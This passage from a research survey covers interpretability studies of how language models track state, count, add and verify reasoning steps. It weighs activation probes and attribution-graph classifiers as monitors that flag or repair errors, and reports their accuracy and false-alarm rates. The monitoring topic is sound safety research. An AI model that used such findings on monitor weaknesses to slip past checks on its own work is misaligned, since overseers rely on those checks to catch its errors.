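This means a disagreement signal can raise false alarms, because a probe can contradict the model with 79 to 93 percent confidence even when its reading reflects nothing in the model. Requiring two separately trained probes to agree would be an easy safeguard, though it would not catch a bias that both had learned from similar data. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model uses the states that the probe can read, because the model only read the sessions and never acted in them.

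### How far current models can track

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which sorts tracking problems into four levels using programs that assign values to variables. At the easiest level, a variable keeps its first value (x = 4). At the second, the program can replace that value with another stated value (x = 4, later x = 2). At the third, the new value depends on the old one (x = x + 5). At the hardest, variables also swap values, as the cups swap places. The model can solve problems at the first two levels by looking up the right line, but at the third and fourth it has to combine many lines.

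The paper tests four recent commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four did well on the first two levels, but on the third and fourth their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, a small fraction of what such models can take in. Two open models with seven billion parameters were at chance on the fourth level at every length. The pretrained models did worse on the same problem when it was written as a series of spreadsheet edits than when it was in the format of a familiar benchmark.

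Real programs contain such problems too. For a set of Python functions, the paper reports the number of steps at which changing a variable would alter the final output. This number was very low for many functions and very high for many others. On the swap problems, errors were more common when it was higher. The number could help predict difficulty, but computing it requires running the program, which already gives the right answer.

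Dai and Fan measured tracking in 33 somewhat older models, using four objects and a growing number of swaps. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 could follow 131 swaps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could follow 46, GPT-5.2 four and Llama 3.3 70B three. Seven models were not reliable at any length. Reasoning extended the limit in 12 of the 13 models tested both ways, typically by a factor of 4.6, whereas it had hardly changed how far the same models could count. GPT-5.2's limit rose from four swaps to at least 700. Reasoning helps more with swaps because the model can go back to each one and write down the new positions, whereas in counting it cannot tie a written number to one of many identical letters.

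Past the limit, the models located the object 20 percent of the time, about as often as they would by guessing among four locations. They still reported the last swap correctly in 89 percent of tests. These are the same kind of silent failure as in the transplant experiment, but they occurred without any edit.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, report that models do worse on longer puzzles even when they write out their reasoning. They gave twelve older models, up to Claude Opus 4.5, puzzles to solve by swapping neighbouring items. Accuracy fell below 50 percent once the shortest solution took 19 to 31 moves. This accuracy understates how well the models track changes, because they also have to find the moves. But their tracking also got worse, with the overlap between the states they wrote down and the states their own moves would produce falling from 83 percent on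 five-move puzzles to 4 percent on fifty-move puzzles. A program that replayed the moves could catch the first mismatch without access to activations.

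## Listing items and stopping at a target

Models write out many procedures besides tracking swaps, such as numbering the items in a list, producing a requested number of words, or working through an algorithm line by line. Each line records the running value in the text, where the model can read it again. The procedure still fails if the model skips an item, repeats one, or stops at the wrong point.

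### When writing the value down helps

Written values help most when the model can match each one to a recognisable place in the input, as it can with swaps but not with identical letters. Dai and Fan tested three models on other tasks whose inputs have such places, including chains of words that point to one another. A model with a counting capacity of 89 followed chains of about 300 links. Another, with a capacity of 115, was 97 percent accurate on a four-state machine given up to 320 inputs.

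When the letters were identical, the effect of reasoning varied widely between models. With a larger output allowance, DeepSeek-V3.2 counted to 12 letters without reasoning and to at least 80 with it. Gemma 4 26B counted to 83 without reasoning, but with reasoning it began to run out of its output allowance at 41 letters.

Language models are better at producing a given number of items than at counting the items in a list. *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zorzi and Testolin, 2025) tested five models on counting repeated words or letters and on writing a word or letter a given number of times, from 10 to 100. No model counted systematically unless told to. When told to count explicitly, the best commercial models almost always produced the right number of items, but all five models did worse at counting a list they were given. When a model produces a list, each number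 belongs to the item it has just written, but when it counts a given list, it also has to match each number to the right item.

### Counting in sections

Dividing a list into sections provides some of the missing landmarks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) put vertical bars into lists of identical words, as in "apple, apple, apple | apple, apple", and asked models to write the count for each section before the total. The table shows how often the total was right.

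| Format | Qwen2.5-7B, 11–20 items | Qwen2.5-7B, 41–50 items | GPT-4o, 91–100 items | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 91–100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list, total only | 38% | 0% | 24% | 20% |
| Plain list, written steps | 45% | 0% | 26% | 60% |
| Sections, total only | 20% | 1% | 11% | 79% |
| Sections, written partial counts | 95% | 24% | 86% | 91% |

The researchers conclude that models need both the sections and the written steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a partial exception, since either one alone helped it greatly.

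In Qwen2.5-7B, the internal counter restarts at each bar between sections, so the last item and last comma of a section encode that section's size. When the model writes a partial count, attention heads in layers 19 to 23 read the count mainly from those two tokens. Setting the tokens' activations to zero made the correct partial count much less likely. When the model writes the total, it attends to the partial counts it has written and hardly at all to the original list.

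A patching experiment confirmed this last step. Suppose one response has partial counts of 7, 4 and 8, and another has 5, 6 and 3. Swapping the activations at the second count changes the totals from 19 and 14 to 21 and 12, even though the written counts stay the same. A program that added up the written counts would catch this error.

The method does not remove the limit in practice. Qwen2.5-7B's sections had six to nine items, so a list of 50 had at most eight sections. If the model handled two sections correctly 95 percent of the time and errors were independent, it would handle eight correctly 81 percent of the time, but the observed rate was 24 percent. Either later sections are harder or the addition often fails. Hasani and colleagues did not compare the internal counts behind right and wrong partial counts, and their layer-by-layer attention averages cover only the correct partial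 counts. So nobody knows whether the last comma still encodes the right number when the model writes a wrong one.

### A written list as a counter

A model can also make its own list of the things it has to count. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, scattered up to 20 short records through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked models how many there were. In the shortest passages, the median accuracy of direct answers fell from 100 percent for three records to 30 percent for ten and zero for twenty. Reasoning before answering raised average accuracy across all counts and lengths by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

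When Qwen3-8B answers directly, some of its heads spread their attention over all the records. When it reasons, heads attend to the next record just before the model lists it. The internal count also becomes sharper. The researchers averaged the activations for each item number, then assigned new activations to the nearest average. This gave the right number for 98 percent of the items in written lists, but for only 46 percent of the records in the passage when the model answered directly. The comparison used only complete, consecutively numbered lists, so the 98 percent may partly reflect the number the model had just written, and it gives no information about lists that miss a record.

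Another experiment used unnumbered lists. The researchers copied the activations of, for example, the sixth item onto the fifth. The model then usually listed the seventh record next, skipping the sixth. This happened in 24 of 30 trials with Qwen3-8B and 21 of 30 with Gemma 4 E4B, compared with 0 and 2 when they copied an item's own activations back. The state at each written item therefore helps determine where the list continues. But that state need not encode a number because, as Shan and colleagues note, the copied activations also carry the record's content, so the model may just look up the record that follows.

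Once the list is complete, the model answers from the list. Setting the activations of the original records to zero left accuracy at 97 percent for Qwen and 70 percent for Gemma, while zeroing those of the written list cut it to 1 percent and 15 percent. A record missing from the list will therefore usually be missing from the total. If a model misses each record independently with probability γ, it lists all *N* records with probability (1 − γ)*ᴺ*, so even a 1 percent chance of missing each record leaves an 82 percent chance of listing all 20.

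### Counting down to a length

To stop at a target, a model must compare its current position with the target position. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced this comparison in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using text with lines of a fixed width. The model infers the width from earlier lines. At character 42 of a 50-character line, eight characters remain, so a nine-character word must go on the next line.

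The character count lies along a curve that twists through about six dimensions of the residual stream. A single dimension would not separate the counts well enough, and a separate dimension for each of 150 counts would be wasteful. The line width lies on a similar curve, and attention heads rotate one curve to line up with the other. If both curves were circles, a head's score for position *p* and width *w* would be proportional to

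cos(ω(*w* − *p* − *d*)),

where ω converts characters into an angle and *d* is the head's offset. The score peaks when *d* characters remain, and several heads with different offsets together estimate the remaining space. Replacing the activations with the average ones for another count changed where the model broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues also built character sequences that divert these heads and disrupt the count, but these are deliberate disturbances rather than ordinary failures.

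T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar curves in open models, using lines of 150 characters. The best linear probe reached an *R*² of 0.87 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.36 in GPT-2. Gemma 2 9B predicted 78 percent of line breaks correctly, while GPT-2 models predicted 12 to 20 percent. The two measures are only loosely related, since Gemma 3 4B had an *R*² of 0.49 although models in its family predicted 64 to 75 percent of breaks. Comparing models also doesn't show whether a model's internal count is wrong when it makes a mistake. Even with an *R*² of 0.87, the probe's typical error is about 16 characters if positions are evenly spread, which is too large to detect a break misplaced by one short word.

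In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) report the same arrangement in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked the model for sentences of a set length that ended in a given word. In a request for a "10-word" sentence, information about the length reaches the "-word" token by about layer 4, and three heads in layer 18 read it from there. Each head is most active at a different stage of the sentence, and their combined output peaks just before the end.

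When the prompt contains several strings of equal length instead of a stated target, the model stores that length at each string's closing mark. Copying the activations at these marks from a prompt with shorter strings made the model end its next string at about the shorter length. A probe built from the heads' output also responded near the ends of tweets, hashes and table cells.

Sentences of up to ten words almost always had the right length, while at 24 words the median error was just under four words. Dunefsky and colleagues did not compare the heads' output between sentences that had the right length and those that didn't. They plotted it against the fraction of each sentence completed, so the plots can't show whether the countdown followed the requested length or the length the model actually wrote.

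Their finding also conflicts with the view of Hou and colleagues that Llama models have no mechanism for comparing a running count with a target. Hou and colleagues looked only at the last layer of the closely related Llama-3.3-70B. The main pattern in its activations followed the number of items when the model counted silently, but mostly showed a dip at each multiple of ten when it numbered them aloud. This analysis could easily miss a comparison in layer 18. Hou and colleagues also cut off each recording at the target, so their data don't cover what happens when the model writes too many items.

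Models' activations also contain an estimate of how many tokens they have left to write, which Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) recovered with a linear probe in *How Much is Left?*. When a model wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction, the estimate jumped by over 70 tokens on average. Steering along the probe's direction made responses longer or shorter. The estimate would show when a model is about to stop, but that may not be when it should stop, so a monitor would have to compare the estimate with the work still to do.

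### Procedures that end early

In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Each step combines two earlier results, for example by subtracting the fourth from the sixth. Average accuracy fell from 63 percent on the shortest procedures to 20 percent on the longest, and models more often wrote too few steps as the procedures got longer. For Qwen3-4B, the share of replies with the right number of steps fell by 54 percentage points, almost entirely because steps were missing.

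The share of replies with a readable answer also fell by an average of 25 points, but a monitor can detect those failures directly. Wrong answers were harder to notice because models rarely corrected them. Accepting a correct answer anywhere in the reply, rather than scoring only the first answer, raised accuracy by 0.03 points.

These numbers partly reflect how models label their steps and how hard the arithmetic is. The researchers counted steps by searching for labels such as "Step 12", so a model that worked without labels would seem to skip steps. Gpt-oss-120b, for example, often answered without writing any labels. Repeated multiplication also produced numbers beyond 10¹⁹⁰, and accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Panda and colleagues didn't measure activations, so their results don't show whether an internal step counter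 had failed. A program can check the answers to procedures this explicit by running the steps itself.

### Counts that come loose from the input

Dai and Fan examined the reasoning behind 697 wrong counts of identical letters. In 434 of them, the answer did not follow from the reasoning shown. The failures fell into four groups:

| What the model did | Traces | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named a number first and then confirmed it, or described a method without applying it | 104 | 15% |
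| Counted its own copy or number sequence instead of the input | 247 | 35% |
| Got the last group wrong, or applied a correct formula to a guessed number | 151 | 22% |
| Recounted until its allowance ran out, or never delivered its result | 195 | 28% |

In the largest group, the model writes "1, 2, 3, ...", but the numbers no longer correspond to letters in the prompt. One trace reached 1,000 before the model wrote that it still had to count the actual string, and 125 traces stopped at a round number. Dai and Fan suggest that the stopping point depends on whatever total the model still holds internally, and that once the model loses that total, it defaults to something like a round number. This explanation would fit the countdown heads, which need a stored length to compare with the current position, but nobody has recorded those heads during such a failure.

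A model can abandon its tally and still answer correctly. One model with a capacity of 132 stopped counting a row of 198 letters at 93, wrote that it would "settle on 198", and was right. Of 80 correct answers beyond the models' capacities, 30 came with no actual enumeration. The length of the reasoning is also a weak sign of whether an answer is right. The median was about 2,100 tokens for correct answers past the limit and 2,700 for wrong numbers. Some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, so the visible text may leave out counting that took place.

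### Testing whether a counter reveals a skipped item

None of these studies tested whether an internal counter reveals an item that the model skipped or repeated without interference. In a complete list, the number of items written always equals the position of the latest item in the source, so a probe trained on complete lists could be reading either. The two separate when the model makes a mistake. Suppose it skips the fourth record:

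| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record just written | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Items written so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

If the probe's reading follows the second row, it doesn't show the omission. If it follows the first, it is one ahead of the list from the fifth record onwards, whereas after a repeated record it would be one behind.

Researchers could run a model many times on the same passages, ask for unnumbered lists, and train the probe only on complete lists. They could then control for difficulty by comparing the probe's readings on complete and faulty lists from the same passage. Using records of varying length would keep the probe from relying on token position. Researchers could test the countdown heads similarly by comparing the distance the heads encode with the requested length minus the words written so far, both in sentences that end at the requested length and in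 those that don't.

Ordinary code can find a missing record if the model copies names exactly, so a probe would be useful mainly when the model paraphrases. The probe would also have to be very accurate. With 98 percent accuracy, it would misread about 20 of every 1,000 items, while a model that omits 1 percent of items would make only 10 omissions. About two in three alarms based on single readings would therefore be false. Because an omission shifts every later reading, the alarm could instead require two shifted readings in a row. This would reduce false alarms to fewer than one per 1,000 items if misreadings are independent.

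## Addition and the model's own checking

Researchers have tested the disagreement signal more thoroughly on addition than on any other procedure. A script can generate and solve as many sums as they need, and a model's first digit already determines much of its answer. Sun and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B on sums of two three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000, such as 327 + 471. The model got about 1 percent wrong, and all but one of its 3,329 errors included a wrong hundreds digit. They therefore probed only for that digit, at the equals sign, just before the model writes it.

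### Two probes at the equals sign

Their circular probe places the ten digits around a circle, 36 degrees apart. It has two weight vectors, **w**₁ and **w**₂, which turn the residual-stream vector **x** into the two coordinates of a point. The angle of that point gives the digit:

θ = atan2(**w**₁·**x**, **w**₂·**x**), *ŷ* = 10θ / 2π.

The function atan2 takes a point's vertical and horizontal coordinates and returns its direction as an angle. Suppose the model is about to answer 327 + 471, which is 798, and a probe trained on correct answers produces the coordinates −3.0 and −0.8. The angle is 255 degrees, so *ŷ* = 255/36 = 7.1, which rounds to 7. A second probe, trained on the digits the model writes, might produce −2.9 and 0.9, which gives 287 degrees and a digit of 8. The two digits differ, so the detector predicts an error. A monitor that can wait for the model to write the digit needs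 only the first probe.

The researchers trained five detectors on 560 sums and tested them on 240, choosing the sums so that the model got about half of them wrong. Three of the detectors compared two separately trained probes (circular, logistic or MLP). A fourth trained two circular probes together, and the fifth was a single MLP trained as an error probe. All five were close to chance in early layers, and the best reached about 95 percent accuracy in the last layers. Results were similar for subtraction mixed with addition, for numbers up to 99,999, and for Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters.

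The probes for the correct digit were also right more than 90 percent of the time. Half of the sums were ones the model got wrong, so even if all the probes' misses fell on those, they would still have found the right digit for about 80 percent of them. The probes were therefore not just reading out the model's answer. But the even split is artificial, and at the model's natural error rate most of the answers flagged as wrong would be right.

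### From plain sums to word problems

Sun and colleagues next tested the detectors on written reasoning. They took addition-only problems from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, replaced the numbers with random three-digit ones, and had Gemma write each step as an equation. Detectors trained on these steps reached 80 to 90 percent accuracy in the last layers. Detectors trained only on plain sums did nearly as well, at around 85 percent.

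The transfer from plain sums is stronger evidence than the results from detectors trained on the word problems. The researchers took the first wrong step from each word-problem solution, or the first step if none was wrong. Wrong steps therefore came later on average, and a detector trained on these steps could have learned to tell late steps from early ones. A detector trained on plain sums could not have learned this shortcut.

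Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, suggest why such detectors transfer. In three Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters, they ranked MLP neurons by their effect on arithmetic in plain expressions, Python code and word problems, and found a small set that matters in all three formats. They then took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. In the largest model, copying about 50 neurons per layer repaired over 97 percent of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying random neurons repaired almost none.

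The successful run had already computed the right answer, so the copied activations may simply have supplied it. The experiment is good evidence that the formats share a pathway, but it doesn't show that the failed runs contained the right answer.

Detectors transfer less well when the reasoning is less structured. Sun and colleagues' best detector was 72 percent accurate when Gemma reasoned in free-form text. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with probes that read the numbers in a prompt from Llama 3.2 1B's activations. Probes trained on mathematical expressions did poorly on ordinary sentences, but probes trained on ordinary sentences worked on both. A monitor for everyday use should therefore probably be trained on ordinary text.

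### Does the probe do the addition?

A probe that gives the correct digit may have added the two numbers itself. Sun and colleagues compared layers and found that their probes could read both numbers at layer 5 but not their sum. This rules out a probe that can add whenever the digits are readable, but not one that can add only when the digits are in a convenient form. Six separate probes read the six digits, whereas a single probe would have to combine them, and it had only 560 examples to learn from. Such a probe might fail at layer 5 and succeed at layer 20, where the model has rearranged the same information.

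The circular probe's success is better evidence. The probe computes only two weighted sums and an angle, which leaves little room for adding digits and handling a carry, yet it did about as well as the MLP. A more direct control would train the same probes to predict something the prompt doesn't ask for, such as the first digit of the difference between the two numbers. If they could do that too, we could infer little about the model from their success on the sum.

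It is also possible that the model computes the parts of the answer and the probe combines them. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *The Shape of Addition*. They asked Qwen3-4B to add three ten-digit numbers and probed its last layer as it wrote the fifth digit of each answer. Each digit depends on the sum of its column and the carry from the columns to its right. Linear classifiers recovered the last digit of the column sum with 98.6 percent accuracy and the carry with 96.8 percent. A probe for the correct digit, which reached 94.9 percent, could therefore be adding the carry to the column sum.

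The probe would then be doing one small step of the addition. Even the column sum was barely readable before layer 24 of 36, so the model had apparently done most of the addition itself. In such a case, the model is better described as having the parts of the answer and combining them wrongly than as having the right answer.

### Errors at the edge of a carry

Most of Qwen3-4B's errors were too high or too low by one, which suggests a wrong carry. Wen and colleagues explain them with a quantity they call the carry potential. If *r*ₚ is the sum of the digits in column *p*, counted from the left, the carry potential of that column is

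Φₚ = *r*ₚ₊₁/10 + *r*ₚ₊₂/100 + *r*ₚ₊₃/1000 + …

and the true carry is Φₚ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 327 + 471, the tens column adds up to 9 and the ones column to 8, so Φ = 0.98 and the carry is 0. The correct digit is 3 + 4 + 0 = 7. A model that estimated Φ as 1.01 would carry a 1 and write 8.

Suppose the model's estimate has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. If δ is the fractional part of Φ, the chance of a wrong carry is

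*Q*(δ/σ) + *Q*((1 − δ)/σ),

where *Q*(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. The best fit for Qwen3-4B was σ = 0.05. At that noise level, a carry potential of 0.98 leads to a wrong digit 34 percent of the time, and one of 0.5 practically never does. The curve accounted for 80 percent of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B showed the same pattern. The noise rose to 0.12 when Qwen3-4B had to add four numbers and to 0.25 when it had to add five.

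This account would explain why an error probe did worst in the same experiment, at 82.4 percent. If Φ is close to a whole number, right and wrong answers both come from activations near the boundary between two digits. A probe can learn to recognise that region, but it would then detect difficult sums rather than errors.

The largest models in the 2026 activation studies of arithmetic described here have only eight billion parameters. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that carries also cause mistakes when much larger frontier reasoning models add two long numbers. It also finds that GPT models misalign the digits of the two numbers because of how the numbers split into tokens, which makes accuracy rise and fall periodically with the numbers' length. A monitor designed around noisy carries might miss these misalignment errors.

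### Multiplication and division

The carry account does not extend to multiplication, at least in small models. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five of them on 16,991 products. For two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, the noisy-carry curve predicted the error rates worse than a flat line did. When this model got the tens digit wrong, its digit and the correct one were both even or both odd in 93 percent of cases, compared with about 44 percent expected by chance. The pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma.

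Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks whether a digit is even or odd more reliably than it tracks the digit itself, but they did not examine activations. If they are right, a probe could correctly read whether a digit should be even or odd and still miss most errors, because most of the wrong digits would match on that property.

Štefánik and colleagues looked for correct results in the activations. Their probes represent whole numbers up to 999 as combinations of sine waves. When the model's answer was wrong, a probe on at least one layer gave the correct result for 57 percent of subtractions, 26 percent of multiplications and 94 percent of divisions. These figures overstate what a monitor could achieve, because they count a correct result on any layer, while a monitor would have to use a layer chosen in advance. The subtraction figure also comes from very few errors, since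 the model solved 99.8 percent of those problems. For multiplication, where the model was wrong about 10 percent of the time, a disagreement between the probe and the model's answer could seldom supply the correct answer.

The researchers also pushed activations towards the pattern for the correct result. At the best settings, this repaired up to 30 percent of wrong products and 42 percent of wrong quotients, but they had to know the correct result first.

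### Using the alarm to repair a sum

When the detector flagged a step in a word problem, Sun and colleagues added a sentence such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the equation. The detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. With the best wording, the model corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps, or 11.8 percent, and left all 22 right steps unchanged. With a more forceful message that called the step "definitely wrong", the model corrected fewer errors and got one of the right steps wrong.

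With only 22 correct steps, the true rate of damage could still be as high as about 13 percent. The experiment used the single MLP as its detector, so it didn't directly test the paired probes or use their main advantage, which is that one of them predicts the correct digit.

Wen and colleagues compared several repairs on their longer sums, in which Qwen3-4B wrote 86.3 percent of digits correctly:

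| Repair | Wrong digits corrected | Right digits kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to redo the digit after an alarm | 0.08% | 99.98% |
| Write the digit from the correct-answer probe | 31.7% | 97.7% |
| Check against column sum and carry, no tolerance | 44.4% | 94.1% |
| Check against column sum and carry, tolerance 0.1 | 30.5% | 98.1% |

Asking the model again almost never helped. One likely reason is that it had to regenerate a single digit in the middle of a long number, whereas Gemma redid a whole equation. Wen and colleagues also report that asking again lowered overall accuracy to 79.9 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the share of correct digits that the model kept.

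The second row shows a weakness of the disagreement signal. On these sums, the probe gave the right digit for only about a third of the model's errors, far below the 80 percent implied by the results from Gemma. The training data may explain part of the difference. Sun and colleagues trained on sums half of which the model had answered wrong, whereas here the model's digits were mostly right, so a probe could do well by repeating them. The sums here were also much harder.

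The last two repairs use one probe for the column sum and another for the carry potential. They accept the model's digit if it equals the column sum plus a plausible carry, and otherwise replace it. If the probes read 7 and 0.98 for the hundreds digit of 327 + 471, a check with no tolerance allows only a carry of 0 and rejects an incorrect 8. With a tolerance of 0.1, the range from 0.88 to 1.08 allows a carry of 0 or 1, so the 8 passes. The tolerance prevents false alarms near a boundary, but most errors also occur there. The repair with tolerance still gave the highest overall accuracy in the comparison, 89.6 percent.

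The carry reading is weaker than the column sum reading. When the researchers replaced the carry probe's reading with the true carry, accuracy rose to 96.0 percent. Using the true column sum instead raised it only to 90.5 percent.

### Why models overlook wrong sums

Bertolazzi and colleagues studied why four small models often fail to detect a wrong sum when they read it back, even though their activations may often contain the correct digit or its parts. Each prompt contained a short worked solution, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and the model had to say whether the reasoning was valid. The researchers put a wrong number in the equation, in the final sentence or in both. A model passed a test only if it rejected the faulty solution and accepted the correct version.

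| Model | Error in the equation | Error in the final sentence | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 59% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99% | 99% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 86% | 12% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 90% | 89% | 41% |

The four models usually accepted "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples" as valid, although they all completed the equation correctly every time when asked to.

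The models seem to check whether the number in the equation matches the one in the final sentence, rather than whether the sum is right. Bertolazzi and colleagues traced this to attention heads in the lower and middle layers that link matching digits, which they call consistency heads. If the equation gives 16 and the final sentence says 13, one such head in layer 12 of Qwen2.5-1.5B links the two 1s but not the 6 and the 3. If the wrong answer, 16, appears in both places, the head's attention looks much as it does for a correct solution.

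To test whether these heads influence the verdict, the researchers ran the model on solutions with the same error in both places. They replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with patterns taken from prompts with an error only in the equation, and scaled the new patterns up by a factor of about three. The model then detected many more of the matching errors, while the same change to six random heads had little effect. Similar replacements worked in the other three models. Because the patterns were scaled up, the experiment shows that the heads can control the verdict, but not how much they normally contribute to it.

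The timing of the computation helps explain why the models rely on such a shallow comparison. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a linear probe could recover the correct sum only in the upper layers, after the consistency heads had made their comparison. A head in layer 12 cannot use a result that forms at layer 22 unless the model has already written that result in its output.

The evidence from the other models is more mixed. The correct sum was partly readable in the middle layers of both Phi-3-Mini and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but Phi-3-Mini was the best at detecting matching errors and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was the worst. Having the sum early may help a model detect these errors, but it evidently isn't enough.

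### Feeding the result back

Bertolazzi and colleagues closed the gap by adding late-layer activations to an early layer. In "5 + 8 = 16", the 1 and the 6 are separate tokens for Qwen2.5-1.5B. At the 1, the model's late layers predict the next digit, which should be 3. They took the residual stream from layer 22 at the 1 and added it to layer 1 at the 6. The middle layers could then use both the written digit and the model's own prediction.

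Accuracy on matching errors rose by about 81 percentage points, and errors in the equation alone remained nearly as easy to detect as before. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini also improved greatly. Llama-3.2-3B improved only modestly, and Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of their method. Another possible reason is that Llama's tokenizer encodes a two-digit number as one token, so the model never has to predict the second digit from the first.

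This repair would be easy to make while the model is running. A model that is writing a sum passes each token through all its layers before it starts on the next, so the layer 22 activations at the 1 are available before the model processes the 6.

However, the researchers inserted the errors themselves, into sums that the models could do. A monitor could catch many such errors more simply, by checking whether the model gave the written digit a low probability. If a model itself writes 898 for 327 + 471, its late layers have favoured the incorrect first 8, so feeding their output back would probably confirm the mistake. The model would then tend to repeat 898 in its final answer, and consistency heads miss errors that match in this way.

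For a model's own mistakes, the correction would need a different signal, such as the digit recovered by the correct-answer probe. A monitor could add the activation pattern for that digit to an early layer, instead of adding the model's own late activations. The middle layers could then compare the recovered 7 with the written 8. This combination is untested, and it could work only when the probe is right.

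## The computation graph of a reasoning step

In a sum, a probe can look for the correct digit, but most reasoning steps have no single quantity to look for. "Multiply 7 by the result: 7 × 14 = 98" contains a correct multiplication, yet the step is wrong if the problem called for an addition first. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces an error detector, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification, that examines how the model arrived at its output. The researchers tested it on steps written by Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

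### From a step to a verdict

The method starts by replacing each of the model's MLP blocks with a transcoder. The numbers inside an MLP block are hard to interpret, because many of them take part in several unrelated computations. A transcoder is a much wider network that learns to imitate the block while using only a few of its units, called features, at a time:

***f*** = TopK(*W*₁***x*** + ***b***₁), ***m*** = *W*₂***f*** + ***b***₂.

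Here ***x*** is the vector of 4,096 numbers that enters the block, and *W*₁ turns it into 131,072 features. TopK keeps the 128 largest features and sets the rest to zero. *W*₂ then turns those 128 into ***m***, an estimate of the block's output. Some features respond to things a person can name, such as multiplication.

The researchers then build an attribution graph, which records what influenced the model's output. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the likeliest next tokens, and "error" nodes for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who apply the same method to computer programs in *CodeCircuit*, write the influence of feature *i* on a later feature *j* as

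*w*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ (***v***ⱼ · *J*ᵢⱼ***u***ᵢ).

Feature *i* has activation *a*ᵢ and writes to the residual stream in direction ***u***ᵢ. Feature *j* reads from direction ***v***ⱼ, and *J*ᵢⱼ describes how the signal changes between them. If *i* has an activation of 3 and each unit raises the input to *j* by 0.2, the connection has a weight of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The weight is a simple product only because the method keeps the attention patterns fixed, so the graph can't show why a head attended to the wrong number.

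Zhao and colleagues build the graph at the last token of the step, so it traces the model's prediction of the next token after "98" rather than its calculation of 98. Features at earlier positions appear only if they influence that prediction.

The third stage reduces the graph to a list of numbers. The researchers keep the nodes and connections that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, then compute a few dozen statistics. These include the number of active features in each layer, their average and maximum activation, the probability of the most likely next token, the share of possible connections that exist (the density), and the shortest path from an input token to the output. A classifier that combines many small decision trees then uses these numbers to predict whether the step is correct.

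This method takes far more computation than a probe. The team trained the transcoders on 32 high-end GPUs, and every reasoning step needs its own graph. They describe the method as a scientific instrument and say it takes too much computation for routine monitoring.

### Scores on three kinds of step

The researchers tested steps from three tasks: generated Boolean expressions such as "(True or False) and True", generated arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, and word problems from GSM8K. A larger Llama model judged whether each step was correct. For the Boolean and arithmetic tasks, a program also checked whether the expression still had its original value after the step, and they kept only the steps where the two judgments agreed. They discarded everything after the first wrong step, because it is unclear what counts as correct once a solution has gone wrong.

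The table gives AUROC and the false-positive rate at 95 percent recall, which is the share of correct steps flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95 percent of incorrect ones. The best baseline depends on the task and the measure.

| | Boolean | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps that are wrong | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| AUROC, graph method | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |
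| AUROC, best baseline | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| AUROC, better of two plain probes | 0.536 | 0.544 | 0.560 |
| False positives at 95% recall, graph method | 79% | 37% | 80% |
| False positives at 95% recall, best baseline | 88% | 63% | 86% |

Only the arithmetic result is strong. The Boolean test set has only about 50 wrong steps, so by a standard formula the Boolean AUROC could plausibly be between 0.68 and 0.84.

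The filtering also removed most of the errors. The model's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 95 percent on expressions with three operators to 53 percent on those with ten, and it got about 9,250 of the 40,000 generated expressions wrong. Yet the final dataset contains only about 1,900 wrong arithmetic steps. Zhao and colleagues note that requiring the judge and the program to agree tends to remove ambiguous errors. The scores therefore apply only to errors that both recognised, which may be easier to detect than the rest.

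### Features that mark an error

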